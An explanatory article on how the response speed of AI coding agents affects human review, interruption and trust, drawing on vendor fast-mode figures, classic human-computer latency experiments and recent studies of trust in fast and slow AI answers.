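# Response latency and human oversight of AI agents: how speed changes reviewing, interrupting and trust

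## What is interaction speed, and why is it called a bottleneck?

Response latency is the time from a person's request to a computer system's response. With AI coding agents it runs from under a second to many minutes, and depending on the length of the wait, people may watch, read along, step in, or do something else. Whether people check a faster agent's work more or less is an open question. No published experiment seems to have given developers the same coding agent at two speeds and measured how carefully they checked its edits, so any answer rests on related experiments, usage records and incidents. The answer also depends on which of several quantities "speed" refers to.

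A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a programming task in several steps. It opens and edits files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), reads the results and continues. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. A turn is everything the agent does between a human message and the moment it stops or hands back control, which may be a single edit or hundreds of tool calls.

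According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, users can review progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions while Work, a sibling of Codex for general office tasks, carries out an assignment. Review means reading or testing what the AI produced, before or after accepting it. An approval prompt is the agent's request for permission to take an action, such as deleting a file. Under an auto-approve setting, the agent acts without such prompts. Interruption means stopping or redirecting the agent mid-turn.

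Trust is a person's stated belief that the output is good, which researchers measure with ratings. Reliance is acting on the output, which they measure from behaviour. Over-reliance is acting on output that is wrong. People can rely on an agent without trusting it much, as when a developer rates an agent as mediocre but still accepts nine in ten of its edits without opening them.

### Where the time in a turn goes

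Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and seeing the first token, or word fragment, of the response. Output speed is how many tokens the model generates per second once it has started. Turn duration is the time from the request to the finished result, including tool calls. Stop latency is the time from a person's command to halt until the agent stops acting.

Improving one kind of speed can leave the others unchanged. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the documentation for a paid setting that raises output speed up to 2.5 times, says the benefit is in output speed, not time to first token. Developers who turn it on should expect to wait about as long for the first word, then see the rest of the text arrive faster. Stop latency depends even less on output speed, because it is determined by how the software handles the stop command and which tool is running at the time.

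For the duration of a whole task, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) gives a sum of four parts:

duration = (output tokens ÷ output speed) + (prefill tokens ÷ prefill speed) + tool time + network overhead

Prefill is the step in which a model processes its input, including the request, the open files and the record of earlier steps, before generating anything. An agent calls its model again after each tool result, so each part of the delay adds up over all the calls in a turn.

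Suppose a turn produces 1,200 output tokens, spends 6 seconds on tools and spends 2 seconds on prefill and network combined. At 60 tokens per second, generation takes 20 seconds and the whole turn takes 28. At 1,000 tokens per second, generation takes 1.2 seconds and the turn takes 9.2. Generation is about 17 times faster, but the turn is only about three times faster. Even if generation were instant, the turn would still take 8 seconds. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share of the total time that part took.

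Both speeds in the example are realistic. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises large customers more than 50 tokens per second for its GPT-5.5 model and more than 80 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, both on a tier that costs extra. WorkOS, a software company, measured a median of 56 tokens per second on that tier in a coding test with four runs. Several of the fastest products now run at 750 to 1,000 tokens per second on chips from Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer.

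The same flattening appears in practice. OpenAI advertised its Ultrafast tier for GPT-5.6 Sol as up to 14 times faster than standard. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports an end-to-end speedup of 5.6 times in Codex on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office and professional tasks. If generation was 14 times faster throughout that test, everything else took about 12% of the original total time and about 65% of the new total. This is a vendor's own measurement, though a vendor has no motive to understate the gain.

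Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, encountered the same problem in its engineering work in October 2025. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues described a model that runs at up to 950 tokens per second, so fast that system delays previously too small to notice became the dominant bottlenecks. The engineers rewrote the components that check code style and execute commands, saving up to 2 seconds per step. Similarly, for Codex-Spark, OpenAI kept a connection open between the user's machine and its servers, and reports that it cut the overhead of each round trip by 80% and the time to first token by half.

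OpenAI's sum doesn't include the time a person takes to respond. If the developer in the invented example also took 10 seconds to answer one approval prompt, the slow turn would grow by about a third, from 28 seconds to 38, while the fast turn would more than double, from 9.2 seconds to 19.2. The delay is the same, but with a fast agent the prompt looks like the main obstacle, so the developer is probably more tempted to switch on auto-approve.

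Reading the output takes even more time. Assume, for illustration, that the 1,200 tokens amount to 900 words and that the developer reads 240 words a minute. Reading everything then takes 3 minutes and 45 seconds, whichever speed the agent runs at. From the request to the end of the review, the slow cycle lasts 253 seconds and the fast one 234, a saving of 7%. To make the whole cycle three times faster, the developer would have to read only about a third of the output. The real ratio will vary a great deal from task to task, because people read code differently from prose and some of an agent's output is internal reasoning that the developer never sees, but no plausible reading speed is close to 1,000 tokens per second.

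### The claim of February 2026

A bottleneck is the stage that limits the speed of a whole process. OpenAI used the word to describe the exchange between person and agent when it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, on 12 February 2026. It wrote, "As models become more capable, interaction speed becomes a clear bottleneck."

OpenAI's announcement does not argue at length that interaction speed is a bottleneck, but the reasoning is easy to infer. When a model gets most things wrong, developers spend their time fixing its output, and a few seconds of waiting hardly matter. Once the model gets most small edits right on the first try, waiting takes up a larger share of their day. OpenAI gave no usage data to support this claim, and it was selling a product meant to reduce the wait.

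Whether the agent's speed is the bottleneck depends on how long checking takes. OpenAI's examples of work for Codex-Spark include targeted edits and interface refinements, with the result visible at once. A developer who asks for a wider margin on a web page can judge the result at a glance, so waiting for the agent is the slowest stage. For a change to the logic of a payment system, the agent's speed would be the bottleneck only if nobody read the code. Reading and testing such a change take minutes, so by the arithmetic above, the agent's speed has very little effect on when the work is safely done.

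Codex-Spark generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI designed it for developers who stay at the keyboard, and says they can interrupt or redirect the model as it works. By default it makes minimal, targeted edits and runs no tests unless the user asks, which OpenAI attributes to tuning the model for speed.

These two defaults have opposite effects on oversight. A small edit leaves less to read, so a developer is more likely to read all of it, but leaving out the tests removes a check that does not depend on anyone's attention. The duration sum also shows why a designer who wants speed would drop the tests, since automatic checks take up a larger share of each turn as the model gets faster. In the invented example, tools take 6 of 28 seconds (21%) at the lower output speed and 6 of 9.2 seconds (65%) at the higher one. If that tool time consisted of tests, leaving them out would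 shorten the faster turn from about 9 seconds to about 3.

### Three ways to make an agent faster

A supplier can shorten the wait by running the same model on better hardware or a larger share of its existing hardware, by offering a smaller model, or by having the model reason less before it answers. Only the hardware changes increase speed without affecting the quality of the output, so researchers studying how speed affects people have to know which method was used.

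Codex-Spark is the clearest case of a smaller model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of agentic software engineering, it scored 58.4% against 77.3% for the full GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. It therefore failed about 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the full model, which gives developers good reason to check its work more, whatever its speed. If a study found that developers reviewed more carefully with Codex-Spark than with the full model, it would be unclear whether the faster answers or the more frequent failures were the cause. The size of this problem varies with the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of agentic software engineering, The Decoder reports that the two models reached similar accuracy, with Codex-Spark taking two to three minutes and the full model 15 to 17.

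Reducing reasoning creates a similar difficulty. Many products let the user set an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before and while it answers. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, fast mode keeps model quality the same at a higher cost, whereas lower effort reduces thinking time, speeds up responses and may lower quality on complex tasks. Users can combine the two settings. Effort levels also aren't comparable across models. OpenAI tells users that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, can outperform the older Sol even when Astra is set to low effort and Sol to high.

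Switching models can involve several of these causes at once. GitLab, a software development platform, found in an internal test that GPT-6 Astra finished a typical run 43.4% faster than GPT-5.6 Sol and used 42.7% fewer tokens. Because the two figures are so close, the time saving probably came almost entirely from writing fewer tokens, not from faster output. Astra also solved fewer tasks, 63.3% against 76.7%. A team that switched from Sol to Astra and then changed its reviewing habits would have been responding to shorter waits, shorter transcripts and more failed patches at the same time.

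Faster serving was rare at the start of 2026 and is now a common option for those who can pay. Anthropic opened fast mode as a research preview on 7 February, five days before Codex-Spark. Willison (2026) noted that day that it cost six times the normal price and that the documentation gave no figure for the speedup, which Anthropic put at 2.5 times on Twitter. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, and acknowledged that real-time speed had until then typically meant using a smaller or more specialised model. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, announced the same tier for the flagship on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* has since added GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a cheaper tier below Ultrafast. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude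 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports a fast mode for Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November.

| Option | What changes | Claimed speed | Price or usage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, Claude Fable 5.2 | Serving | Up to 2.5 times standard | Twice the standard price | Mediasat |
| Fast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol | Serving | Up to 2.5 times standard | Twice the standard price | OpenAI |
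| Ultrafast, GPT-6 Astra | Serving | Up to 8 times standard | On the $500 plan, uses the allowance at 8 times the standard rate | Harris; OpenAI |
| Codex-Spark | Smaller model | Over 1,000 tokens per second | Separate usage limits | OpenAI |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | Less reasoning | No fixed figure | Same price per token | Anthropic |

Faster serving therefore makes it possible to test the effect of speed alone, provided quality stays the same. Suppliers say it does, though Cerebras supports this with only its own test. Records of ordinary use can't isolate the effect by themselves, because people choose when to pay for speed. Anthropic recommends fast mode for rapid iteration and live debugging, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. Comparing fast and standard sessions would therefore mean comparing short, closely watched jobs with long, unattended ones, and the fast sessions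 would show more human involvement even if speed had no effect.

The names of speed settings are also unreliable. WorkOS found that fast mode in Codex ran about 1.4 times faster than Codex's standard setting, but only as fast as the standard setting of OpenAI's API, the interface other software uses to call the model. The test was small, with four runs per condition, but it is a reason to record times in seconds rather than the names of settings.

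Claude Code allows a comparison closer to what researchers need. When a user reaches the fast-mode rate limit, the software falls back to standard speed, shows a grey icon to indicate this, and returns to fast mode after a cooldown. The same person then works with the same model at two speeds, often on the same task. The switch isn't random, because it follows heavy use, but comparing how people review just before and just after it would avoid most of the problems above.

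### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that speed keeps people involved. A developer who gets an answer within seconds still remembers what she asked for and can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. When a run takes long enough, GitLab says, she leaves it in the background and starts something else, then returns to reread her own request and review changes she last thought about half an hour ago. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Cerebras says that tasks which used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can switch to other work. Cognition also wants to avoid breaking the user's concentration, and its target for an edit is under five seconds. All of these statements come from companies that sell fast agents, and they describe how the work feels without measuring how many errors people catch.

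The opposite expectation is that people's judgement won't keep up with faster agents. An agent can produce in a second what takes minutes to read, the next result is always close at hand, and each pause to check is longer relative to the rest of the work. A developer may therefore come to skim, accept what looks right, and discover problems later. On this view, the old waits were accidentally useful because they left time to think about what the agent ought to be doing, and designers might have reason to restore some of them deliberately. OpenAI says that when its own engineers use Ultrafast during system failures, the tier shortens the time between noticing a signal, testing a hypothesis and choosing the next action, while the engineers remain responsible for judgement and deployment. That leaves open whether they can exercise this responsibility properly in the shorter time.

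The two expectations differ on what people do with the time they save. In the invented example, faster generation frees about 19 seconds per turn. Review improves if the developer uses that time to read, but if she uses it to make the next request, she has more code to review and gives each line less attention. Both could happen in the same office, with closer review of small, visible edits and less attention to long changes in hidden logic.

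Interruptions could fall as speed increases even while involvement rises, so counting them will not settle the matter on its own. A 28-second turn with 20 seconds of streaming text gives an attentive person time to notice a wrong direction and stop it. A 9-second turn in which the text appears in about one second hardly does, so a person would naturally let it finish and then undo it or ask again. The share of wrong edits that people catch before those edits do any harm, measured at each speed with the same model, could distinguish between the two expectations.

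## What did faster computers do to people's planning and errors?

From the late 1960s, researchers varied the response time of ordinary computers and counted people's commands and mistakes. People carried out every step themselves, and the wait was usually the time between entering a command and seeing its result. The experiments therefore concern how people plan and make errors in their own work, and any conclusion drawn from them about checking an agent's work is a prediction.

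### The thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

Interface designers still use three figures for response time: about 0.1 seconds for a response to feel immediate, about 1 second to keep a train of thought intact, and about 10 seconds before attention drifts. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats the 1- and 10-second figures as rough heuristics, not precise cut-offs.

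The history of the figures supports that caution. In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968), Robert Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, listed 17 kinds of exchange between a person and a computer and proposed time limits for nearly all of them. He allowed 0.1 seconds for a sign that a key press had registered, 1 second for the next page of a text and 2 seconds for looking up a record. He thought that a person who waited more than about 15 seconds was no longer in conversation with the machine. He had not measured these limits, which he called "best calculated guesses", and he asked for tests with practised users doing real work.

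Miller's reasoning has held up better than his numbers. Someone working on a problem holds the goal and intermediate results in short-term memory, where they fade during a wait. A delay therefore does the most harm partway through a task and the least after a "closure", the sense of having finished something. Miller also argued that efficiency falls in sudden drops as delays lengthen. Once a person's attention has moved elsewhere, a system that responds in ten seconds may be no better than one that takes a minute.

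Later measurements differ on where such drops occur. Goodman and Spence (1978) had 30 people adjust five parameters until a curve fitted inside a target region. *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers* (Shneiderman, 1984) reports that participants took just over 500 seconds with display response times of either 0.16 or 0.72 seconds, and about 50% longer at 1.49 seconds. Responses faster than 0.72 seconds saved no time in that task, whereas IBM's programmers sped up most when response times fell below that point.

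In the invented example, the coding turn fell from 28 seconds to 9.2, which is below the ten-second threshold. Miller's account predicts that the developer will more often still have her request in mind when the faster result arrives. It also predicts that a long wait will disrupt her work less after she has handed over a self-contained job than while she is tracing a fault.

### Sub-second response at IBM

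By the early 1980s IBM was arguing that even a two-second response time was too slow. *The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time* (1982), by IBM performance specialists Doherty and Thadhani, reports how many commands a user completed in an hour at each response time. Dividing an hour by that number gives the time per command, and subtracting the computer's response time gives the time the user took.

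| Computer's response time | Commands per hour | Total time per command | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 180 | 20.0 s | 17.0 s |
| 2.0 s | 208 | 17.3 s | 15.3 s |
| 1.0 s | 252 | 14.3 s | 13.3 s |
| 0.6 s | 279 | 12.9 s | 12.3 s |
| 0.3 s | 371 | 9.7 s | 9.4 s |

Each command takes 10.3 seconds less in the fastest row than in the slowest, and only 2.7 of those seconds are time the computer saved. The other 7.6 come from people starting their next command sooner. Doherty argued that programmers keep a sequence of actions in mind and have to rebuild it after a delay. If so, the 7.6 seconds were wasted. But people could also have used that time to look over the last result and think about the next step. Counting commands can't show which explanation is right, and Shneiderman objected that it doesn't measure productivity either.

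IBM's programming site in Portsmouth, England, measured finished work on a project where managers gave each programmer a terminal and cut the response time from 2.3 seconds to 0.84. The team produced 14.4 function points (a measure of a program's size and complexity) per programmer per month, compared with 9.1 on a similar project six months earlier. Testers filed 3.0 trouble reports per hundred function points, compared with 6.9 on the earlier project. Doherty and Thadhani add that the programmers explored a wider range of solutions than usual.

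This is the best evidence in the older literature that speed keeps people involved, because output and quality rose together. However, it comes from comparing one project with an earlier one. Shneiderman cites a 1984 account of what appears to be the same trial, in which the comparison group had 1.8 people to each terminal, so private terminals could explain part of the gain. IBM also sold the computers that made fast response possible, and the brochure gives a rise from 99 to 336 transactions an hour as 339% when it is 239%. Still, the lower fault rate is evidence against the claim that speed always makes programmers careless. If the same holds for agents, developers with a fast one should try more alternative designs before settling on one.

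### Errors at different speeds

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, reviewed the experiments that counted errors. People nearly always preferred the faster system and got more work done on it, but their error rates depended on the task.

In Weinberg's 1981 study, 120 students took a computer lesson on distillation, with responses after either 0.33 or 1.25 seconds. In the question-and-answer part, the fast group averaged 11.1 errors and the slow group 4.7. Guessing quickly made sense there, because a wrong guess carried little penalty and brought a hint. In another part, the students had to keep a running distillation within bounds, and the fast group did better, breaching them 28 times against the slow group's 35. The faster responses let them correct a drift sooner.

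Haste did more harm in an office. Barber and Lucas (1983), in *System Response Time, Operator Productivity and Job Satisfaction*, studied clerks who assigned telephone equipment to service requests, a job needing ten or more exchanges with the computer each time. Shneiderman reports that 49 of 287 transactions (17%) contained errors when the response took 4 seconds, compared with 16 of 222 (7%) at 12 seconds and 70 of 151 (46%) at 24 seconds. Barber and Lucas had expected errors to increase with response time. Shneiderman attributes the errors at 4 seconds to hasty decisions, and those at 24 seconds to frustration and the burden on memory.

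Cutting the response time from 12 seconds to 4 gave 32 more correct transactions and 33 more faulty ones in the same working time. That is a net gain only if the benefit of a correct transaction outweighs the burden of finding and repairing a faulty one. The study doesn't show that 12 seconds is ideal, even for clerks. The normal response time averaged 6 seconds, and the researchers slowed 29 terminals to an average of 14 seconds for only four days, so some of the errors at long delays may reflect people's irritation at an unfamiliar wait.

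Several studies found no effect. Butler (1983) varied the response time in simple data entry from 2 to 32 seconds, and the error rate did not change, perhaps because copying data takes little planning. Dannenbring (1983) had novices and experienced programmers debug a 25-line program with delays of 0, 5 or 10 seconds, and neither their speed nor their satisfaction changed. The study was preliminary and the program very short, but debugging is closer to a developer's work than working on telephone circuits is.

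The speed at which text appeared also affected errors. Bevan (1981) had 24 people read a lesson as it appeared on a screen, and they made the most errors at 60 characters per second, the fastest rate in his first experiment. His second experiment included 480 characters per second, which filled the screen in two or three seconds, and people made an intermediate number of errors at that rate. Eight people liked it best and eight liked it least, the latter saying they "felt rushed, although they knew there was no need to be". At roughly four characters per token, 60 and 480 characters per second are 15 and 120 tokens per second. People may try to keep up with text that arrives slightly faster than they read, but set their own pace when it arrives all at once. The worst rate differed between Bevan's two experiments, so this idea needs testing with code.

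### Why costly steps make people plan

Thinking before acting is worthwhile when an action is slow or laborious, but when it is quick and easy to reverse, trying something and correcting it may take less effort than working out the answer in advance. Psychologists use the term rational analysis for explaining behaviour this way, as a sensible response to the time and effort that actions require.

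In a 1998 experiment, Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne tested the idea with the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they reach a target order. Some players moved a tile by pressing a function key, while others had to type a string of characters. Those who had to type paused longer between moves, needed fewer moves, and showed more planning in their spoken commentary.

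In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) then tested different kinds of obstacle separately. In a slide-jump puzzle, they made only the undo command harder to use. In the eight-puzzle, they added a lockout, which briefly stopped the player from doing anything after every move. Both changes led to more planning and shorter solutions, and a lockout had the same effect in an office administration task. The undo result matters for agents because people planned more even though only undoing a move, not making one, had become harder.

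David Gilmore and Megan Barker at the University of Nottingham measured the size of the effect in a replication, which Gilmore summarized in *Interface Design* (1995). They compared response times of 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. Among people who clicked directly on the tiles, those with the fast response averaged 93 moves per puzzle and those with the slow response averaged 35. The fast group still spent less time waiting, about 47 seconds per puzzle compared with 88. The effect was smaller when people clicked on separate buttons instead of tiles. Gilmore's summary does not include the number of participants.

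People can make up for a very slow computer by planning enough. In another experiment that Shneiderman reviewed, Grossberg and colleagues (1976) gave four experienced users complex calculations to do on a computer whose responses took an average of 1, 4, 16 or 64 seconds. The time to a solution hardly changed, because at 64 seconds the users issued far fewer commands and thought longer between them. Four people are too few to establish a general rule.

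Forcing people to plan does not reliably improve their performance. In *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, Chambers (2006) made players of the eight-puzzle specify three moves in advance, and they did no better and possibly worse. A scoreboard that rewarded looking ahead did help. Slower responses also improved performance on puzzles about pouring water between jars, but players adapted to the delay and its effect was weaker. A developer may therefore think less when an agent makes her approve a written plan than when it gives her a reason to want a good one.

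In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971) gave 20 people a planning problem and temporarily locked 12 of them out of the computer after each set of results. Those with a five-minute lockout did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute lockout was disruptive, especially for experienced users. Some people said they had felt pressed to respond to the computer before they were ready.

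### The cost of looking

None of these puzzles varied how easily players could see the goal. Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2006), in *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind*, varied that as well. Their 72 students rearranged coloured blocks to match a target pattern. Half moved a block with an arrow key, and half typed a command that took about 2.5 seconds longer. Separately, a third of the students could always see the target, a third had to move the mouse over it, and a third had to do that and wait 2.5 seconds each time.

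Students were more careful when moves were slow. They needed 35.8 moves per puzzle, compared with 44.6 when moves were fast, looked at the target 29 times instead of 19, and declared a wrong pattern finished about half as often. Having to wait to see the target made them less careful. They looked at it about 5 times per puzzle, compared with 49 when it was always visible, and made nearly nine moves between looks. They also needed more moves and declared a wrong pattern finished three times as often, although the rate was low throughout.

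This is the closest parallel in the older research to reviewing an agent's edits. A faster agent shortens the wait for each action but not the time it takes to read a change, so developers will probably let more edits go by between checks. Slowing the agent may not fix this, because when students had to wait longer to look at the target, the time or effort a move took no longer affected how often they looked. Waldron and colleagues thought this was probably a ceiling effect. If the finding also holds for agents, making review easier will improve oversight more than slowing generation.

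Liu and Heer (2014) added 500 milliseconds of delay to each action in an interactive visualisation. According to Tan and colleagues' summary, people then explored the data less broadly, and the number or quality of their observations fell. Delay had improved performance in the puzzle experiments. The results differ because an unnecessary move in the eight-puzzle is wasted, while each action in data exploration shows the person something new, so taking fewer actions means learning less. Miller had predicted the narrower exploration in 1968, when he wrote that users without conversational speed would leave promising alternatives unexamined.

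Reviewing code is mostly exploration. A developer opens the changed file, looks for other places that call the same function, runs a test and asks the agent why it made a choice. If Liu and Heer's result applies here, even half a second of delay on each step would reduce how much she finds. The same delay before the agent's edits might do no harm or lead her to word the request better.

### When is a cheap retry safe?

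A developer who treats a fast agent as something to try and correct is doing what the puzzle players did. Whether that is sensible depends on what a failed attempt costs, and a small sum makes the condition plain. Suppose that planning for *p* seconds avoids *n* failed attempts, each of which takes *t* seconds to run and *c* seconds to check and undo. Planning saves time when

*n* × (*t* + *c*) > *p*

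A developer might spend 20 seconds on planning that avoids one failed attempt. If she can judge the result at a glance and undo it instantly, *c*, the time spent checking and undoing, is close to zero. Planning then saves time with the 28-second turn but not with the 9.2-second turn, so it makes sense to stop planning as the agent gets faster. If checking and undoing take a minute, a failed attempt takes 88 seconds at the slower speed and 69 at the faster one, and planning saves time at both. Greater speed therefore justifies less planning only when checking and undoing are quick. A developer who skips the check also experiences *c* as zero, so she may feel that retrying takes little time, when whoever finds the fault later will have to spend that time instead.

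Shneiderman had reached a similar rule for ordinary software. A faster pace generally raises productivity if people can easily detect and correct their errors. If errors are hard to detect or have serious consequences, a slower pace may be better. Anyone can see a misplaced button and restore the old version, but a missing permission check is hard to detect because the page looks right and the program runs. People may notice at once that a command has deleted customer records by mistake, but they can't undo it, so a slower pace may be better there too.

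Agents complicate the comparison in two ways. The old experiments made people more careful about their own moves, but someone who plans a request well can still miss a mistake that the agent introduced. A single request can also set off hundreds of actions, so asking for a retry in one sentence may produce a long change to inspect. However, fast modes cost more, so a developer who pays by the token may plan carefully even when the wait is short.

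Habits could outlast the conditions that made them reasonable. When Gilmore moved all his participants to the same interface for two new puzzles, those who had trained with slow responses still used fewer moves. If the same holds for AI agents, a developer who learns to work by quick retries on page layouts will keep doing so on database changes, at least for a while, even if the agent there is slower.

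## Do people trust faster answers more?

Researchers have tested whether people trust a computer's answer more when it arrives faster, and their results conflict. People rated slower answers higher in some experiments and lower in others. Most of the effects are small, and hardly any of the researchers measured whether people caught wrong answers.

### Chatbot answers after 2, 9 and 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to everyday use of an AI assistant. They gave 240 American adults a chat window connected to GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. Each person always waited the same time for the first token, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and text then arrived at 25 tokens per second for everyone. About half the participants did three creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for a study platform. The others did three advice tasks, such as improving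 a reply to a friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist.

The delay made no detectable difference to how people used the chatbot. They sent about six prompts in the creation tasks and five in the advice tasks. Only 13 people edited an earlier prompt, and 16 asked for a new version of an answer. Nine in ten copied some of the chatbot's text at least once.

Two of the participants' seven later ratings varied with the delay. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 with a 2-second delay and 6.44 with 9 seconds, and the 20-second group's rating did not differ reliably from either. The groups' average trustworthiness ratings ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 and did not differ significantly.

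These effects are small, about 0.3 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). Chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 7 times in 1,000 for thoughtfulness and about 28 times in 1,000 for usefulness. With seven ratings tested, a common correction sets the threshold for statistical significance at about 7 in 1,000, so thoughtfulness is borderline and usefulness falls short.

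The null result for trust also doesn't rule out a small effect, because the researchers chose a sample only large enough to detect medium-sized ones. The groups' average trust ratings spanned 0.39 points, slightly more than the gap in thoughtfulness, but groups of about 40 people will differ that much by chance, so the spread isn't evidence of an effect.

The main limitation for coding agents is that even the fast condition was slow. A 300-token answer took 12 seconds to finish after the first token, so the 2-second group waited about 14 seconds for the whole text and the 20-second group about 32. The fastest coding products generate that much text in less than half a second. The researchers also planted no errors, so we don't know whether the fast group would have missed more. Participants couldn't interrupt an answer either, because the interface disabled sending, editing and regenerating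 while it was on its way.

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 45% said in their comments that it had little or no effect on them, 31% thought the AI was deliberating, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Twelve people said they had changed how they worked, for instance by putting more into each prompt or double-checking the output, and seven of them had the 20-second delay. This resembles the extra planning that O'Hara and Payne found in their puzzles, but the effect was too weak or too rare to show up in the number of prompts.

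Some accounts of the experiment overstate its findings. WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, reported that people rated slower responses as more useful and intelligent "despite identical output across conditions". Participants did not rate intelligence, and GPT-4o wrote a new answer to every prompt, so the outputs were not identical. Random assignment should even out such differences on average, but they add noise. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, the engineering school's own account, warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems. That is possible, but trust ratings in this experiment did not differ with response speed.

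### Slow algorithms and slow colleagues

An earlier set of seven studies with 1,928 participants suggests the opposite. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and receiving a prediction from a colleague or from an algorithm named StatCast. They read that the prediction had come, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause", but did not have to wait themselves.

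People preferred slow predictions from a colleague but fast ones from an algorithm. In the third study, they rated the accuracy of the colleague's slow predictions at 4.85 out of 7 and of the fast ones at 3.34. The algorithm's slow predictions scored 4.69 and its fast ones 4.91, a difference about a seventh as large.

Slow predictions seem to have reduced people's trust in the algorithm, but fast ones don't seem to have increased it. In the sixth study, participants rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and ask a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 after slow predictions, 3.48 after fast ones, and 3.54 in a separate group that knew nothing about the response time. If the same holds for coding agents, making an agent faster would increase trust only where people had found the old wait suspicious.

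In the last study, Efendić and colleagues showed 200 people twelve predictions for English second-tier football matches, each with a stated response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. To measure reliance, they had participants choose three predictions to bet on and paid them five pence for each that came true. Participants picked fast predictions 63.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if speed had not mattered. The fast predictions were no better than the slow ones, because the researchers assigned the times at random. Americans, who knew less about the league, chose fast predictions 67.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for British participants.

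In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked aloud to nine virtual reality characters, who replied after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. Participants found the characters less competent and were less willing to talk to them again when replies took 6.5 seconds rather than 1.5. Thirty-one of the 54 chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite. When a character filled the pause with a gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see", the wait felt shorter, but ratings of competence did not rise reliably. The paper concludes that delay affects trust, though its questions covered reliability and competence together and did not measure trust directly.

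By contrast, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) found that students showed less algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, when the AI took longer to respond. Their laboratory study, *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion in Fast and Slow Thinking Tasks*, gave 116 students advice from an AI and paid them according to their performance.

### What does a delay signal?

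People often take the time spent on something as evidence of its quality, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Efendić and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Justin Kruger and others in which people compared two paintings by the same artist. Participants preferred whichever painting they believed had taken 18 hours rather than 4.

A chatbot's delay can also look like effort, but effort reassures people only when the task seems to need it. In the third study by Efendić and colleagues, 81% of people thought predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. They believed that slower predictions took more effort, whether they came from a colleague or an algorithm. People who thought the colleague had put in more effort tended to rate the colleague's prediction as more accurate, but perceived effort made no difference to how accurate they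 thought the algorithm was.

The researchers then varied the difficulty directly by telling participants that a prediction rested on nine or ten pieces of information, which made it easy, or on one or two, which made it very difficult. When the task was difficult, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, they preferred fast predictions in one version of the study and had no clear preference in the other. Difficulty did not fully explain the results, because slowness still improved ratings of colleagues' predictions more than ratings of the algorithm's in both versions. With 100 people in each version, the effect on the algorithm alone was not significant.

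In a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) tested the same idea with chatbots. She showed people prepared answers to simple and complex questions after 0.4 or 6 seconds and asked whether they believed each one. She expected the short wait to make answers to simple questions more believable, and the long wait to do the same for complex questions. Her text experiment had 36 participants and her voice experiment had 34, so only a large effect would have been easy to detect.

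The table compares what the difficulty explanation predicts with what happened. The predictions for the studies by Tan, Maslych and Lebedeva and their colleagues are inferred from the kind of task, because they depend on how hard participants thought the task was for an AI.

| Study | Task | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | Sales and football forecasts by an algorithm | Fast preferred | Fast preferred |
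| Tan and colleagues | Writing and advice | Slow preferred | Slow more thoughtful, no difference in trust |
| Maslych and colleagues | Spoken errands in a shop, hotel and museum | Fast preferred | Fast preferred |
| Lebedeva and colleagues | Tasks for quick or slow thinking | Depends on the task | Slow preferred in both |
| Lavnikevich, text | Simple and complex questions | Depends on the question | Predicted pattern, not significant |
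| Lavnikevich, voice | Simple and complex questions | Depends on the question | Fast slightly preferred, predicted pattern absent |

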